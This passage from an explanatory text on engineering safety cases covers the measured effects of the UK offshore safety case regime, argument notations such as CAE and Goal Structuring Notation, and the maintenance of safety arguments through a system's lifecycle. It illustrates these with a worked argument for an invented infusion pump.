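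The Ministry of Defence had similar trouble, most seriously in 2006, when a Nimrod aircraft caught fire because of a fatal hazard its safety case had missed. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the review of that loss, recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would not start by assuming the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea.

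ISO 26262 is a standard, not a law, and a carmaker can follow it without sending its safety case to any government. The FDA reads the cases that pump makers submit, but it only recommends writing them. English housing law is closer to the offshore model because it makes the safety case a legal duty, though people were often living in the buildings long before anyone had to write one.

### What HSE measured offshore

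HSE's 1995 evaluation is the most detailed official attempt to measure the effect of a safety case law. One of its five studies compared the risk of death on 13 installations before and after planned improvements. The analysts multiplied each installation's yearly risk per person by the number of people exposed, counting crews on leave as well as those on board. This gave a total of 4 expected deaths a year before the improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall.

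The yearly risk per person was above 1 in 1,000 on seven installations before the work and on only one afterwards, where it stayed at 5.2 in 1,000. That platform had no permanent crew, so the workers who visited it may have faced less risk than the yearly figure.

These are predictions based on figures from the companies and their contractors, and much of the work was still to be done. HSE chose the 13 cases, which covered about 8 per cent of offshore workers, because they contained enough numbers. It did not test whether they represented the industry. The Oil & Gas Journal article describes the fall as a reduction already achieved "through the safety case regime", but HSE wrote only of a potential reduction and said that other causes had probably contributed.

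The evaluation also estimated that the regulations had cost between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995. HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over the 15 years to 2006, mostly from fewer small accidents. By 1995, companies could put a money value on only a small part of the benefit, though all of them reported other benefits, such as less lost production.

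Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed managers and workers for HSE. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other 12 named Cullen's report as the main influence. Among 1,102 people who returned a questionnaire at heliports and on flights, 72 per cent felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted case. But more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the cases, and 19 per cent of safety representatives did not seem to know that management had to consult them.

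### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Other changes were made in the North Sea at about the same time as the 1992 regulations. In 1989 the government required emergency valves on pipelines, and companies altered their platforms after studying Piper Alpha. Automation and smaller crews reduced the number of people exposed. The regulations are therefore unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

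The date of the law is also a poor dividing line, because companies knew from Cullen's inquiry that safety cases were coming and some acted early. Improvements made in 1991 because of the expected law would count as "before", so a comparison could also understate the law's effect. Every installation in British waters had to comply, so there was no similar group of British platforms without safety cases to serve as a control.

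Accident counts could in principle replace the companies' predictions. Small accidents are frequent enough to show a trend, but disasters, the main target of the regulations, are too rare. Suppose a disaster like Piper Alpha would happen on average once in 25 years without safety cases, and the regime cuts this rate by 90 per cent. The chance of a decade without a disaster would be about 67 per cent without the regime and 96 per cent with it. Such a decade would be only about 1.4 times as likely with the regime as without it, so it would do little to show whether the regime works.

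Later reviews have relied more on opinion. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) recommended keeping the 2005 regulations, which by then covered only inland waters such as estuaries, where no company was operating. For the same review, HSE asked companies, safety representatives and regulators about the wider regime, and the vast majority called it the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. These people know the regime well, but they may favour it because they have built their careers and procedures around it.

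### Should the United States copy it?

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and led to the largest oil spill in US waters. A British review led by Geoffrey Maitland, a professor of energy engineering, found that the British regime already had important features the American one had lacked. In 2011 the US presidential commission on the spill recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. American regulators required offshore companies to run a safety management system, but not to submit a safety case for acceptance.

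Supporters of the British model can point out that drilling technology changes faster than detailed rules, and that the company knows its own rig best. The strongest objection is that the regulator needs enough specialists to challenge each case, and that it is harder to prove in court that an argument is weak than that a valve is missing. HSE had about 225 existing installations to assess before its deadline, whereas the Gulf had thousands of platforms in 2010. Even in Britain, the 2005 reform cut the typical number of submissions over a platform's 25-year life from 16 to 6, partly so that HSE's staff could spend more time on inspection.

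One accident under the American rules cannot show that a safety case would have prevented it, so the British finding after Deepwater Horizon doesn't settle the matter. The two countries' practices are also hard to separate completely. By 1995, three large oil companies had told the Aberdeen researchers that they were applying a safety case approach worldwide, including where no law required one.

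## Notations for arguments, from the 1990s

A company could satisfy the safety case laws with several volumes of prose and still leave readers to work out the argument for themselves. Rushby quotes a 1995 paper by three University of York researchers, who had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could follow its reasoning. The arguments they extracted were often convincing. SCSC calls this kind of extraction "industrial archaeology". Reviewers who have to do it can spend whole rounds of comments on presentation before they reach the content.

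In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety functions, including the emergency shutdown. The engineers preparing the British safety case had no good way to fit the computers into it. According to Rushby, they decided that a case must contain an explicit argument for why its evidence met its goals. Companies continued to write that argument as continuous text. It was not until the 1990s that specialists gave it a structure that readers could see on the page.

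### Toulmin's model of argument

Much of that structure came from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he divided everyday and professional arguments into a few parts, each with its own job. Applied to the invented pump's hardware limiter, the main ones are:

- **Claim:** the limiter will stop the motor on the ward when the flow passes the ceiling.
- **Data:** the limiter stopped the motor in the maker's bench tests.
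- **Warrant:** a limiter that works on the bench also works on the ward.
- **Backing:** for earlier models, the ward records matched the bench results.
- **Rebuttal:** unless something on the ward, such as a voltage fault, disables the limiter's sensor.

Prose usually leaves out the warrant, the step that links the evidence to the claim. "The limiter passed its tests, so it will protect patients" sounds reasonable, and most readers will assume without noticing that the limiter will work on the ward as it did on the bench. Once the maker has written that assumption down, a technician who knows that the bench has a steadier power supply than the ward can object to it.

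Rushby regards Toulmin's influence on safety cases as unfortunate. In classical logic, anyone who accepts "A implies B" and "A" must accept "B", whatever the letters stand for, so a reviewer can check the reasoning separately from the facts. Toulmin wanted to cover fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and in his model the reasoning depends on the subject. Rushby would keep the reasoning separate from the facts, though he accepts that safety arguments cannot be complete proofs.

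In practice the two views are closer than this suggests. The warrant can become a premise, such as "if limiters that pass the bench tests work on the ward, and this limiter passed, then it will work on the ward." The logic is then trivial and all the doubt is in a premise that engineers can investigate, so the important thing is to write that premise down.

### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The safety consultancy Adelard based its CAE notation on Toulmin's model and on its own work in the 1980s, which included assessing the computer-based protection system for the Sizewell B reactor. Bishop and colleagues explain that a claim is the same in both, Toulmin's data become the evidence, and the argument node combines the warrant with its backing. Their scheme has no counterpart to Toulmin's rebuttal.

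In a CAE diagram, arrows run upwards from the evidence, through an argument node, to the claim that the evidence supports. That claim can support a higher one through another argument node. The text in an argument node can be long, because its author has to explain why the step is justified. Authors sometimes connect evidence directly to a claim, but users of the notation discourage this.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish three types of argument, given here from most to least preferred, other things being equal. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as when an engineer proves from the clamp's mechanism that it must close when the power fails. A probabilistic argument uses statistics, such as the limiter's success in 999 of every 1,000 cases. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly connected to the claim, such as the maker's use of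 a recognised quality standard.

Adelard has also sorted the steps that recur in real cases into standard building blocks. Each block has a side-warrant, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. The table follows Rushby's account of the blocks and uses examples from the pump.

| Block | What the step does | Pump example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Overdoses from equipment, typing errors and attacks are all rare enough | No other cause matters, and the three together stay within the limit |
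| Substitution | Carries a claim from one thing to an equivalent one | The wards' limiters work as well as the tested ones | They have the same design and similar working conditions |
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Overdoses are rare" becomes "fewer than one harmful overdose in a million infusions" | The precise claim captures what the vague one was meant to promise |
| Calculation | Works out one claim from others | Overdose frequency × share that do harm | The formula fits the situation |
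| Evidence incorporation | Connects a lowest-level claim to evidence | Test report for the limiter | The report establishes that exact claim |

Decomposition is the most common block and the easiest to misuse. An author can divide a system by component, function, operating mode, environment or life stage, among other things. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list omitted hazards, since dividing by hazard is one of the most common ways to organise a case. He suggests that Adelard may treat this as a form of division by environment.

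Whether a division works depends on the property. If no component of a program can raise a run-time error, it may follow that the whole program cannot. But nobody can show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Some properties need a different claim for each part. In one of Rushby's examples, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2, a total of 9, so the claim holds only if the mechanism connecting them adds no more than 1 millisecond. The side-warrant has to cover the connections as well as the parts. Dividing the argument for the original pump by components would have missed the connection through its shared power supply.

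### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, influenced by Toulmin and by goal-based methods for specifying software. Users from industry and universities agreed on a standard between 2007 and 2011, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published Version 3 in May 2021. The core notation has six elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author puts in it |
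|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, or a reference to a document that the reader needs |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
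| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing this goal or strategy |

Two kinds of link connect the elements of a GSN diagram. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. SupportedBy arrows point from a claim to its support, whereas arrows in CAE point from the support to the claim. A rectangle holds a claim in GSN but evidence in CAE.

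A strategy is a comment on the reasoning. SCSC compares it to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. The claims and their support should form the same argument without the strategies, so strategies are optional, as are justifications. Rushby dislikes this because readers who see no strategy may each imagine a different one.

Contexts and assumptions apply to the goal or strategy they are attached to and to everything beneath it, so the author doesn't need to repeat them. A justification applies only to the goal or strategy it is attached to.

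Context has caused the most disagreement. Suppose the top goal about the pump has a context reading "Pump with software version 3.2". This could just define the pump under discussion, or it could also assert that the pumps on the wards run version 3.2. That assertion would need evidence, which a context node cannot have. Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon of NASA found three possible readings of such nodes and warned that a mismatch between readers could have serious consequences. Version 3 of the GSN standard, published later, says that a context limits the scope of a claim, but also that a contextual statement makes an assertion, so it doesn't fully settle the question. A careful author will put anything that could turn out false in a goal.

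A hollow diamond below a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has deliberately not supported it yet. Without the diamond, a reader couldn't tell whether the support was left out on purpose or by mistake.

A diagram is ill-formed if it breaks the rules of the notation. For example, it may contain a loop in which a goal supports itself, or a link that SCSC doesn't permit, such as one from a strategy straight to a solution. A goal must be a statement that could be true or false, so "Limiter testing" is not a valid goal. Unsupported goals and disconnected fragments are also faults if they remain at the final review.

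Software that inspected only shapes and arrows would miss other mistakes. In one SCSC example, an author attaches a fault tree to a failure-rate claim as context. The notation allows this link, but the fault tree is evidence and belongs in a solution. In another example, the context reads "System has no common mode failures", which should be an assumption.

### Building the pump's argument

Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, set out a six-step method for building a GSN argument from the top down in his 1998 doctoral thesis, which the opening pages of the standard misdate to 1988. In this example, the pump's maker follows the method after giving the limiter a separate power supply, which lowers the fault tree's estimate from 6.1 to 1.1 overdoses per million infusions. The pump's claims are now labelled G, for goal, because C usually labels a context in GSN.

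1. **Identify the goal.** G1 is "The pump is acceptably safe for drug infusions on the hospital's general wards."
2. **Define the basis of the goal.** Context C1 refers to the pump's design documents and C2 to a description of the wards and their adult patients. "Acceptably safe" needs no definition at this point, because the rest of the argument has to show what it means.
3. **Identify a strategy.** S1 is "Argument over each identified hazard."
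4. **Define the basis of the strategy.** C3 refers to the maker's list of hazards. Assumption A1 is "The list contains every credible hazard."
5. **Elaborate the strategy.** The maker writes a goal for each hazard on the list. G2 is "The risk from overdose is acceptable" and G3 is "The risk from underdose is acceptable."
6. **Identify solutions.** No goal is specific enough yet for evidence to support it directly, so the maker returns to the first step with G2.

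On the second pass, the maker divides G2 by cause. G4 covers equipment failures, G5 covers typing errors by nurses, and G6 covers intruders on the network. The maker marks G3, G5 and G6 as undeveloped. G6 will need its own evidence, since an intruder can keep trying until the limiter fails. Until the maker has supported all three, and the goals for any other hazards on the list, the chief medical officer has no complete argument for G1.

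The third pass develops G4 down to evidence. Each statement supports the goal or strategy it is indented under, except the two assumptions, which are linked to S4 by InContextOf.

- G4. Equipment failures cause a harmful overdose in fewer than one infusion in a million.
  - S3. Argument by multiplying the frequency of overdoses by the share that do harm.
    - G7. Equipment failures cause an overdose in at most 1.1 of every million infusions.
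      - S4. Argument from the fault tree and the failure figures it uses.
        - A2 (assumption). The failures that the tree multiplies together are independent.
        - A3 (assumption). The tree includes every equipment failure that can cause an overdose.
        - G9. The fault tree gives 1.1 overdoses per million infusions.
          - Sn1. Fault tree for overdose.
        - G10. The limiter stops the motor in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases of excess flow.
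          - Sn2. Bench tests of the limiter.
          - Sn3. Service records showing that the wards' pumps carry the tested limiter.
        - G11. The rate software, the tubing and the clamp fail no more often than the tree supposes.
          - Sn4. Failure records from pumps in service.
    - G8. At most half of these overdoses do harm.
      - Sn5. Clinical review of past overdoses.

Half of 1.1 is 0.55, so G4 follows if G7 and G8 are true. The argument needs the illustrative figure in G8 because 1.1 by itself is above the limit.

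SCSC's G10 allows several solutions under one goal but includes a warning that the reader may not see what each contributes. Here the tests and the service records support the goal in different ways, so under G10 the argument would probably need a small change to two goals, each with one solution, to make this clear.

### Where the independence assumption belongs

The fault tree's result depends on the rate software and the limiter failing independently, and the maker has to record that assumption somewhere in the diagram.

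The assumption cannot go on Sn1, because GSN has no InContextOf link from a solution. It could go on G9, but that would not help, because "The fault tree gives 1.1" describes a calculation and stays true even if the failures are not independent. The assumption matters in the step from that calculation to G7, which is about real pumps, so it belongs on S4. According to SCSC, an assumption attached to a strategy concerns how the supporting goals support the parent goal.

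While the limiter and the rate software still shared a power supply, A2 was false, and harmful overdoses were about three times as frequent as G4 allows. The diagram would have looked the same, but a technician who read A2 and knew about the shared supply could have objected.

Assumption A2 by definition has no support, and it has already failed once. The maker would do better to replace it with a goal such as "No single fault both makes the motor race and disables the limiter", supported by an analysis of everything the two parts still share. The new goal will have its own assumptions, for instance that the analysts found every shared element. The maker cannot remove all assumptions, but it can move them to points where readers find them easier to accept.

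Assumptions also apply only to the elements below them. A2 applies to everything beneath S4, but a chief medical officer who reads only the top two levels will see G1 and its hazards but not A2. If G4 depends heavily on A2, the maker should tell her so in the text accompanying the diagram.

### When the evidence falls short

A small error in the limiter's figure could put the risk above the limit. If the bench tests can support only 998 stops in every 1,000, the limiter's assumed failure rate doubles, the overdose frequency rises from 1.1 to 2.1 per million, and the harmful share comes to 1.05, just above the limit.

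SCSC advises an author in this position to look first for more evidence. If there is none, the author has to weaken the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then work upwards and check every claim that depended on it. G10 becomes 998 in 1,000, G7 becomes 2.1, and G4 is false as written. The maker can improve the limiter or ask the hospital to accept a higher limit, but it shouldn't leave G4 unchanged.

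Many makers will have the test reports before they have an argument. SCSC therefore adapts Kelly's steps to run from the bottom up. The author asks what each report shows, writes that as a goal, and combines these goals into higher ones until they reach a claim that the case has to support. At each level the author checks the argument below for gaps. In SCSC's example, which starts from a fault tree, this check may reveal that the case must also show that the failures have no common cause. Finding the right claims takes skill, and SCSC recommends the method only to people with experience of GSN.

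An author who works upwards from existing reports may also be tempted to shape the claims to fit them. SCSC warns against forcing evidence to support goals it doesn't directly relate to.

### What a link means

An author who draws links from G4 through a strategy to G7 and G8 is claiming that G7 and G8, if both true, are enough to establish G4. The links form a single inference, so a reader cannot accept one and reject the other. The inference may be invalid even if the links are drawn correctly.

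A well-formed diagram can contain a worthless argument. SCSC gives the example of somebody who argues that a system is safe because the sky is blue. In GSN this would be one goal supported by another, and the second could cite a weather report as its solution. The flaws in real cases are less obvious. In another example, a vehicle is travelling at 80 miles an hour, and it seems to follow that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle turns out to be on a private road, the premise is still true but the conclusion no longer follows, and inspecting the original diagram would not have revealed this.

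Most steps in a safety case are open to such surprises because they are inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. GSN uses the same arrow for a mathematical proof, a thousand tests and an expert's opinion, so the arrow does not show how strong a step is. Counting the links does not show the strength of the argument either, because ten items of evidence that all rely on the same faulty flow sensor are worth little more than one.

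For this reason SCSC separates checking the form of an argument from criticising it. Reviewers first check that they understand the argument, then look for faults such as loops and missing support, and then ask whether the author has explained each step. Finally, they ask whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion. This stage takes the most knowledge of the system. For the pump, it would need somebody who understands power supplies.

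### Modules and contracts

The argument above covers one cause of one hazard and already has about twenty elements. A complete case is too large for one person to write, and parts of it may belong to different companies. GSN therefore lets authors divide an argument into modules, each of which can hold its own goals and evidence.

Suppose an outside supplier makes the limiter. The supplier could write a limiter module containing G10, the test results and the reasons for trusting them. If the supplier marks G10 as public, the pump's maker can refer to it through an "away goal", a copy of the claim labelled with the name of its home module. The supplier can keep the details of its design private by publishing only an interface, which lists the public goals, the context in which they hold and any support they need from elsewhere.

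A contract records how a goal in one module supports a goal in another. It can be a simple table or a small GSN argument. The writer must match the goals, check that the two modules' contexts agree, confirm that each reference points to something that exists, and decide whether the support is sufficient. SCSC gives the example of a property that must hold seven days a week and a supporting argument that covers only Monday to Friday. That contract is invalid even if the supporting argument is flawless.

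The pump's maker could have found the voltage fault in the same way. If the supplier had written "with a stable power supply" as the context for G10, the maker would have had to ask whether the pump provided one. This check works only if the supplier thinks to record the condition. SCSC admits that deciding what context to record for a complex system is extremely difficult, and gives the example of a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the one in the product.

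Two modules may support each other as long as this creates no loop. If each company sees only the other's interface, neither may be able to follow the chain far enough to rule one out, so somebody with access to both modules should check. In 2015, before Version 3 extended the modular notation, Rushby doubted that GSN covered all the necessary details and wanted tools to check that a claim's context holds wherever the claim is used. Version 3 requires authors to compare contexts, but the comparison remains a matter of judgement, and the software support it describes is mainly for cross-references.

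### Patterns

Many arguments have the same structure. The argument for the maker's next pump will also have a hazard list, a goal for each hazard and evidence that the safeguards work. A GSN pattern is a reusable argument with gaps, which the author fills in for a particular system. A goal in a pattern might read "The risk from {hazard} is acceptable". Extra symbols show which parts the author may repeat, omit or choose between. A solid ball on a link, for example, means that the author can repeat the linked goal for each hazard.

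If the copies differ only in their details, the author can keep one template and put the details in a table. In SCSC's aircraft example, one template covers the brake software, which has three hazards, and the fuel software, which has two. The argument for the fuel software alone fills a page when written out. A table saves space, but the reader has to notice any blank row and work out whether the author left it blank on purpose.

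A pattern should come with a written description of its purpose, the situations it suits, common mistakes and the work still to do after filling it in. This matters because a pattern can carry an old assumption into a new system. Suppose the maker's earlier pump had a limiter with its own power supply, and the maker turned the safety argument for it into a pattern called "Hazard controlled by an independent safeguard". An engineer could fill in the pattern for a cheaper pump with a single power supply and produce a well-formed but false argument.

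Rushby thinks the conditions for a single CAE block are easier to state than those for a whole pattern, because a pattern covers many steps. He still considers both extremely valuable and would like authors to use ones that other engineers have reviewed. He points to work by Yuan and Kelly that gives authors critical questions to answer before they adopt a standard argument. For the pump's pattern, an obvious question would be what the safeguard shares with the thing it guards against.

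### A common data model

Modules and patterns are more useful if companies can exchange them in a form that software can read. A person looking at a picture of a diagram can see that a rectangle is a goal, but software needs a file that identifies each goal, the links between goals and the evidence beneath them. If the limiter's supplier and the pump's maker use different programs, one of them may have to redraw the whole argument by hand.

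The Object Management Group, an industry body that sets software standards, published the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) to give assurance-case tools a common format. A metamodel defines what kinds of item a file can contain and how they may relate. Tools that follow SACM can read each other's arguments and display them in their own way. Rushby reported in 2015 that many tools supported it. Some contributors to the GSN standard also worked on SACM, and the GSN community publishes a model that shows how the two correspond.

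A shared format was needed partly because the notations had gaps. Descriptions of CAE, for example, didn't explain how names and references should work across a large argument, and left this to the tools. Rushby warned that different tools might adopt different solutions and make exchange harder. A shared format helps with this, but it can only transfer what the author recorded. If the supplier used a context node to define its limiter and the maker reads the node as a promise about the limiters on the wards, the two companies will disagree about what it means even if the file arrives intact.

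## Keeping the graph current through the lifecycle

The pump's argument in GSN describes a finished pump. But the maker has to start the argument before the pump has been designed, and the pump keeps changing after the hospital accepts it. Unless somebody revises the argument, it soon stops matching the pump.

### Preliminary, interim and operational cases

Companies have often left the safety case until after design and testing. *Building a Preliminary Safety Case* (Kelly, Bate and colleagues, 1997) describes two risks in this. The company may face a costly late redesign, as at Hartlepool, and the engineers may have forgotten by then why they chose a safeguard or made an assumption.

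Defence Standard 00-55, a British standard for safety-critical military software, therefore called for at least three versions of the case.

| Version | When the developer issues it | What it must settle before work goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After reviewing the requirements, before detailed design | The scope, the main hazards, the failure targets, and the kind of argument and evidence the developer will offer |
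| Interim | After the initial design and the first validation work | Whether the design can still support that argument |
| Operational | Just before the system enters service | Whether the evidence is complete |

A preliminary case has no test results to cite, so most of its goals are undeveloped. It is useful because the customer or regulator can object to the plan, although any agreement at this stage may be informal and the list of hazards may still change. The maker of the invented pump might have promised "a limiter independent of the rate software" in its preliminary case. A reviewer could have asked what the limiter and the software would share, and the maker could have given the limiter its own power supply before building any pumps.

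Kelly and colleagues worked through the method for an aircraft engine controller that spread its computing over several processors, a new approach that they expected certifiers to examine closely. The argument started from a limit of about one aircraft loss from engine failure per 100,000 flight hours and allocated a tenth of that limit to the controller. The designers couldn't predict how much processing capacity the software would need, so they made the system easy to extend and recorded the reason in the argument. The published argument is a simplified version from a development project, so it shows how to plan a case but not whether the plan held up in testing.

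The stages vary between projects. An aircraft may need an extra safety case before flight trials. The UK Ministry of Defence also expects an updated safety case report to support the business case at Main Gate, its main investment decision, and to cover the weaknesses of the recommended option as well as its strengths.

### Recording a risk decision

Engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of a system's hazards and what they have done about each. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, treats the log as the main store of hazard information and the safety case as only a summary of it. The case adds each hazard's residual risk and compares that risk with the acceptance criteria.

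In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid show how to fill in a hazard log, using an experimental computer-aided braking system for cars. They asked six questions about each of the system's 11 data flows, such as what would happen if the data came late or not at all. These 66 questions led them to seven hazards, including brakes that respond out of proportion to the driver's demand. The log listed each hazard's severity, the analysis that found it and the analyses that followed. They also found that companies had difficulty linking early analyses to the resulting design decisions, and that usually only the hazard log held this information.

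A graph can make the connection. Here is the record for one cause of overdose in the invented pump, with illustrative figures.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard log | Overdose. The fault tree showed that a voltage fault in the shared power supply could cause it alone. |
| Safety requirement | No single fault may both make the motor race and disable the limiter. |
| Claim | G4: equipment failures cause a harmful overdose in fewer than one infusion in a million. |
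| Evidence | Fault tree, limiter tests, service records, clinical review of past overdoses |
| Acceptance criterion | The limit in G4, and no further safeguard that is reasonably practicable |
| Option rejected | A second limiter, at five times the value of its benefit |
| Residual risk | 0.55 harmful overdoses per million infusions |
| Accepted by | The chief medical officer, for adults on general wards, with software version 3.2 and drug library version 7 |
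| Assumptions | The failures that the fault tree multiplies are independent, and the tree is complete. |

The graph needs to show the calculation beside the rejected option. A second limiter would prevent nearly all of the one overdose per million that still comes from the motor, or about two over the pumps' life. Using the same values as for the separate power supply, that benefit is worth £200,000. The hospital uses a disproportion factor of 2, so it rejected the limiter because its £1 million cost exceeded £400,000. Somebody who later finds a limiter for £300,000 can then see that the decision needs reopening.

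Over the pumps' whole life, a residual risk of 0.55 per million means the chief medical officer, who signed off on that risk, should expect about one patient to suffer a harmful overdose from equipment failure.

GSN has no core symbol for the person who accepts a risk. The engine controller's argument, written in an early form of the notation, used a stakeholder symbol to identify the customer as the judge of what was "acceptable". An author using the current core notation can instead attach a context node that refers to the signed acceptance.

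Many organisations record the same risk in a risk register. An entry might read "Pump overdose: likelihood 1, severity 5, score 5; owner, head of medical devices". A manager can sort hundreds of entries in a minute and see whom to call, which is hard to do with a graph. But a frequent nuisance, with likelihood 5 and severity 1, gets the same score. The entry also doesn't record whether the acceptance covers the children's ward, so a new chief medical officer who needs to know must ask the owner, who may have left. Wilson and colleagues observed that a safety case often depends on individuals who know the system well, because nobody has written down the assumptions behind its design. A hospital can use both records by adding the claim's label, G4, to the register entry.

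### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid (1999), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, consider updates almost inevitable even if nobody alters the system, because the first case rests on predictions that operators must later reconcile with experience. Regulators may also add rules after an accident, or an owner may want to run a reactor beyond its planned life. Some changes are hard to notice. Train drivers who hear a warning buzzer too often may learn to cancel it by reflex, and an argument that relies on their attention fails even though the train has not changed.

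Their process has a damage phase (steps 1 to 3) and a recovery phase (steps 4 and 5):

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or context in the graph that it affects.
3. Follow the links to every claim that may depend on that item, and judge which claims still hold.
4. Choose a repair, and check what else the repair would disturb.
5. Rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

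The rules for step 3 are deliberately pessimistic. A change to a goal or solution casts doubt on the links to its parents, its children and its context. A change to a context node casts doubt on the goal or strategy it is attached to and on everything beneath that goal or strategy. An engineer then decides which of these doubts are justified.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists want to issue version 8 of the drug library, which adds a painkiller at five times the usual strength for patients who must limit their fluid intake. The pump's software and hardware stay the same. Since drawing the argument, the maker has supported G5, its claim about typing errors, by replaying errors recorded on the wards against version 7. The fault-tree strategy now also assumes (A4) that equipment failures cause an overdose only when the flow passes the limiter's ceiling.

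The maker listed the library's version in C1, the context of the top goal, so under the rules the whole argument is in doubt. Four items need the most thought.

| Item | Claims that rest on it | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of typing errors | G5, G2, G1 | Version 8 rejects 96 of every 100 dangerous errors, and G5 needs 95. G5 holds. |
| Clinical review of past overdoses | G8, G4, G2, G1 | Clinicians now expect 60 per cent of overdoses to do harm, so G8, which allows half, is false. |
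| Assumption A4 | G7, G4, G2, G1 | False for the new drug |
| Bench tests of the limiter | G10, G7, G4, G2, G1 | No impact, because the library does not alter the limiter |

Losing G8 alone does little damage. If 60 per cent of the 1.1 overdoses per million infusions are harmful, the rate of harmful overdoses is 0.66 per million, still below the limit of 1. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claims above.

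The failure of A4 is much worse. Suppose the limiter's ceiling is 60 millilitres an hour and the drugs in version 7 run at 40 to 50. A fault that keeps the flow below the ceiling gives the patient at most 1.5 times the intended dose, which the hospital's clinicians don't count as an overdose. The new, stronger drug runs at 8 to 10 millilitres an hour. If a fault drives the motor at 50, the patient receives at least five times the intended dose, and the limiter doesn't act. The rate software fails in 1,000 of every million infusions. If one failure in ten produces such a flow, the new drug will cause 100 overdoses per million infusions even when every limiter works as designed.

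Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the author can weaken the requirement, narrow the context or find more evidence. Nobody would accept a limit a hundred times higher, and more evidence cannot make a false assumption true. The hospital could narrow the context by keeping the drug off these pumps. It could also change the equipment by reserving some pumps for the drug and setting their ceilings to 12 millilitres an hour, which would restore A4 because 12 is again one and a half times 8.

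The repair is a change, so the engineer has to go back to step 2. The maker ran its bench tests at a ceiling of 60, so the "no impact" decision no longer stands, and the limiter needs new tests at 12. A nurse could also hang the strong drug on an ordinary pump, so the hazard log needs a new entry. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason for every "no impact" decision, and here the engineer could use that note to see which decision to reopen. The chief medical officer must then decide again whether to accept the risk, because her earlier acceptance was for version 7.

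A claim can also survive a flaw in its evidence if it has a second, independent kind of support. In Kelly and McDermid's reactor example, a control system had to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the program gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, but somebody then found a flaw in the analysis tool. Tests also supported the 5-second claim by a comfortable margin, so it could stand while the engineers reran the analysis with a corrected tool. They could have dropped the analysis, but the argument would have been weaker.

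The method depends on what the author recorded. If the maker had not recorded A4, nothing in the graph would have directed the engineer to the limiter's ceiling. GSN also has no link between items of evidence, so a reader cannot see which fault trees use a revised failure rate. Kelly and McDermid advise tracing such effects before turning to the argument.

They built the process into a York program called Safety Argument Manager (SAM), and found such software vital for all but trivial examples. Their reactor case was a worked illustration based on details from another document. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat (2015), in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, applied the main steps of a maintenance process to a real industrial system, but had to extend the process to identify the consequences of a change.

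### Testing the assumptions in service

Change impact analysis begins only when somebody notices a change. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a more active approach, in which operators use data from the running system to check whether the designers' assumptions still hold. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in their *Dynamic Assurance Cases* slides, describe an older, contrasting attitude that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after operation begins. This attitude gives a company a reason not to update its argument.

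The maker has to choose what to monitor, and the top claim is usually a poor choice. Suppose the wards give 20,000 infusions a month. Even if harmful overdoses were ten times as frequent as the maker estimates, about 90 per cent of months would pass without one, so a month without one is weak evidence for the top claim.

The assumptions lower down are easier to test. One assumption in the fault tree is that the rate software fails in 1 of every 1,000 infusions, or about 20 times a month. The maker could start a review whenever the pumps log 30 or more failures in a month. If the assumption is right, chance alone will trigger a review in about 2 per cent of months, or once every four years. If the failure rate has doubled, the chance of a review in the first month is about 96 per cent. A doubling would push harmful overdoses just above the limit, as would a doubling of the limiter's failure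 rate. Denney, Menzies and Pai call measurements of this kind "safety performance indicators", a term that also appears in UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles.

The limiter's figure is harder to check, because 20 software failures a month give the limiter only about 20 chances to fail, far too few to confirm that it works 999 times in 1,000. But if the figure were right and the failures were independent, two limiter failures in the same month would happen by chance about once in 5,000 months. The maker could therefore treat a second failure in a month as a sign that something, such as another shared part, is disabling the limiters.

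Other triggers, such as a pump reporting the wrong software version or appearing on the children's ward, need no statistics. The pumps could also record how quickly nurses silence each alarm, which might reveal that nurses have the same habit as the train drivers.

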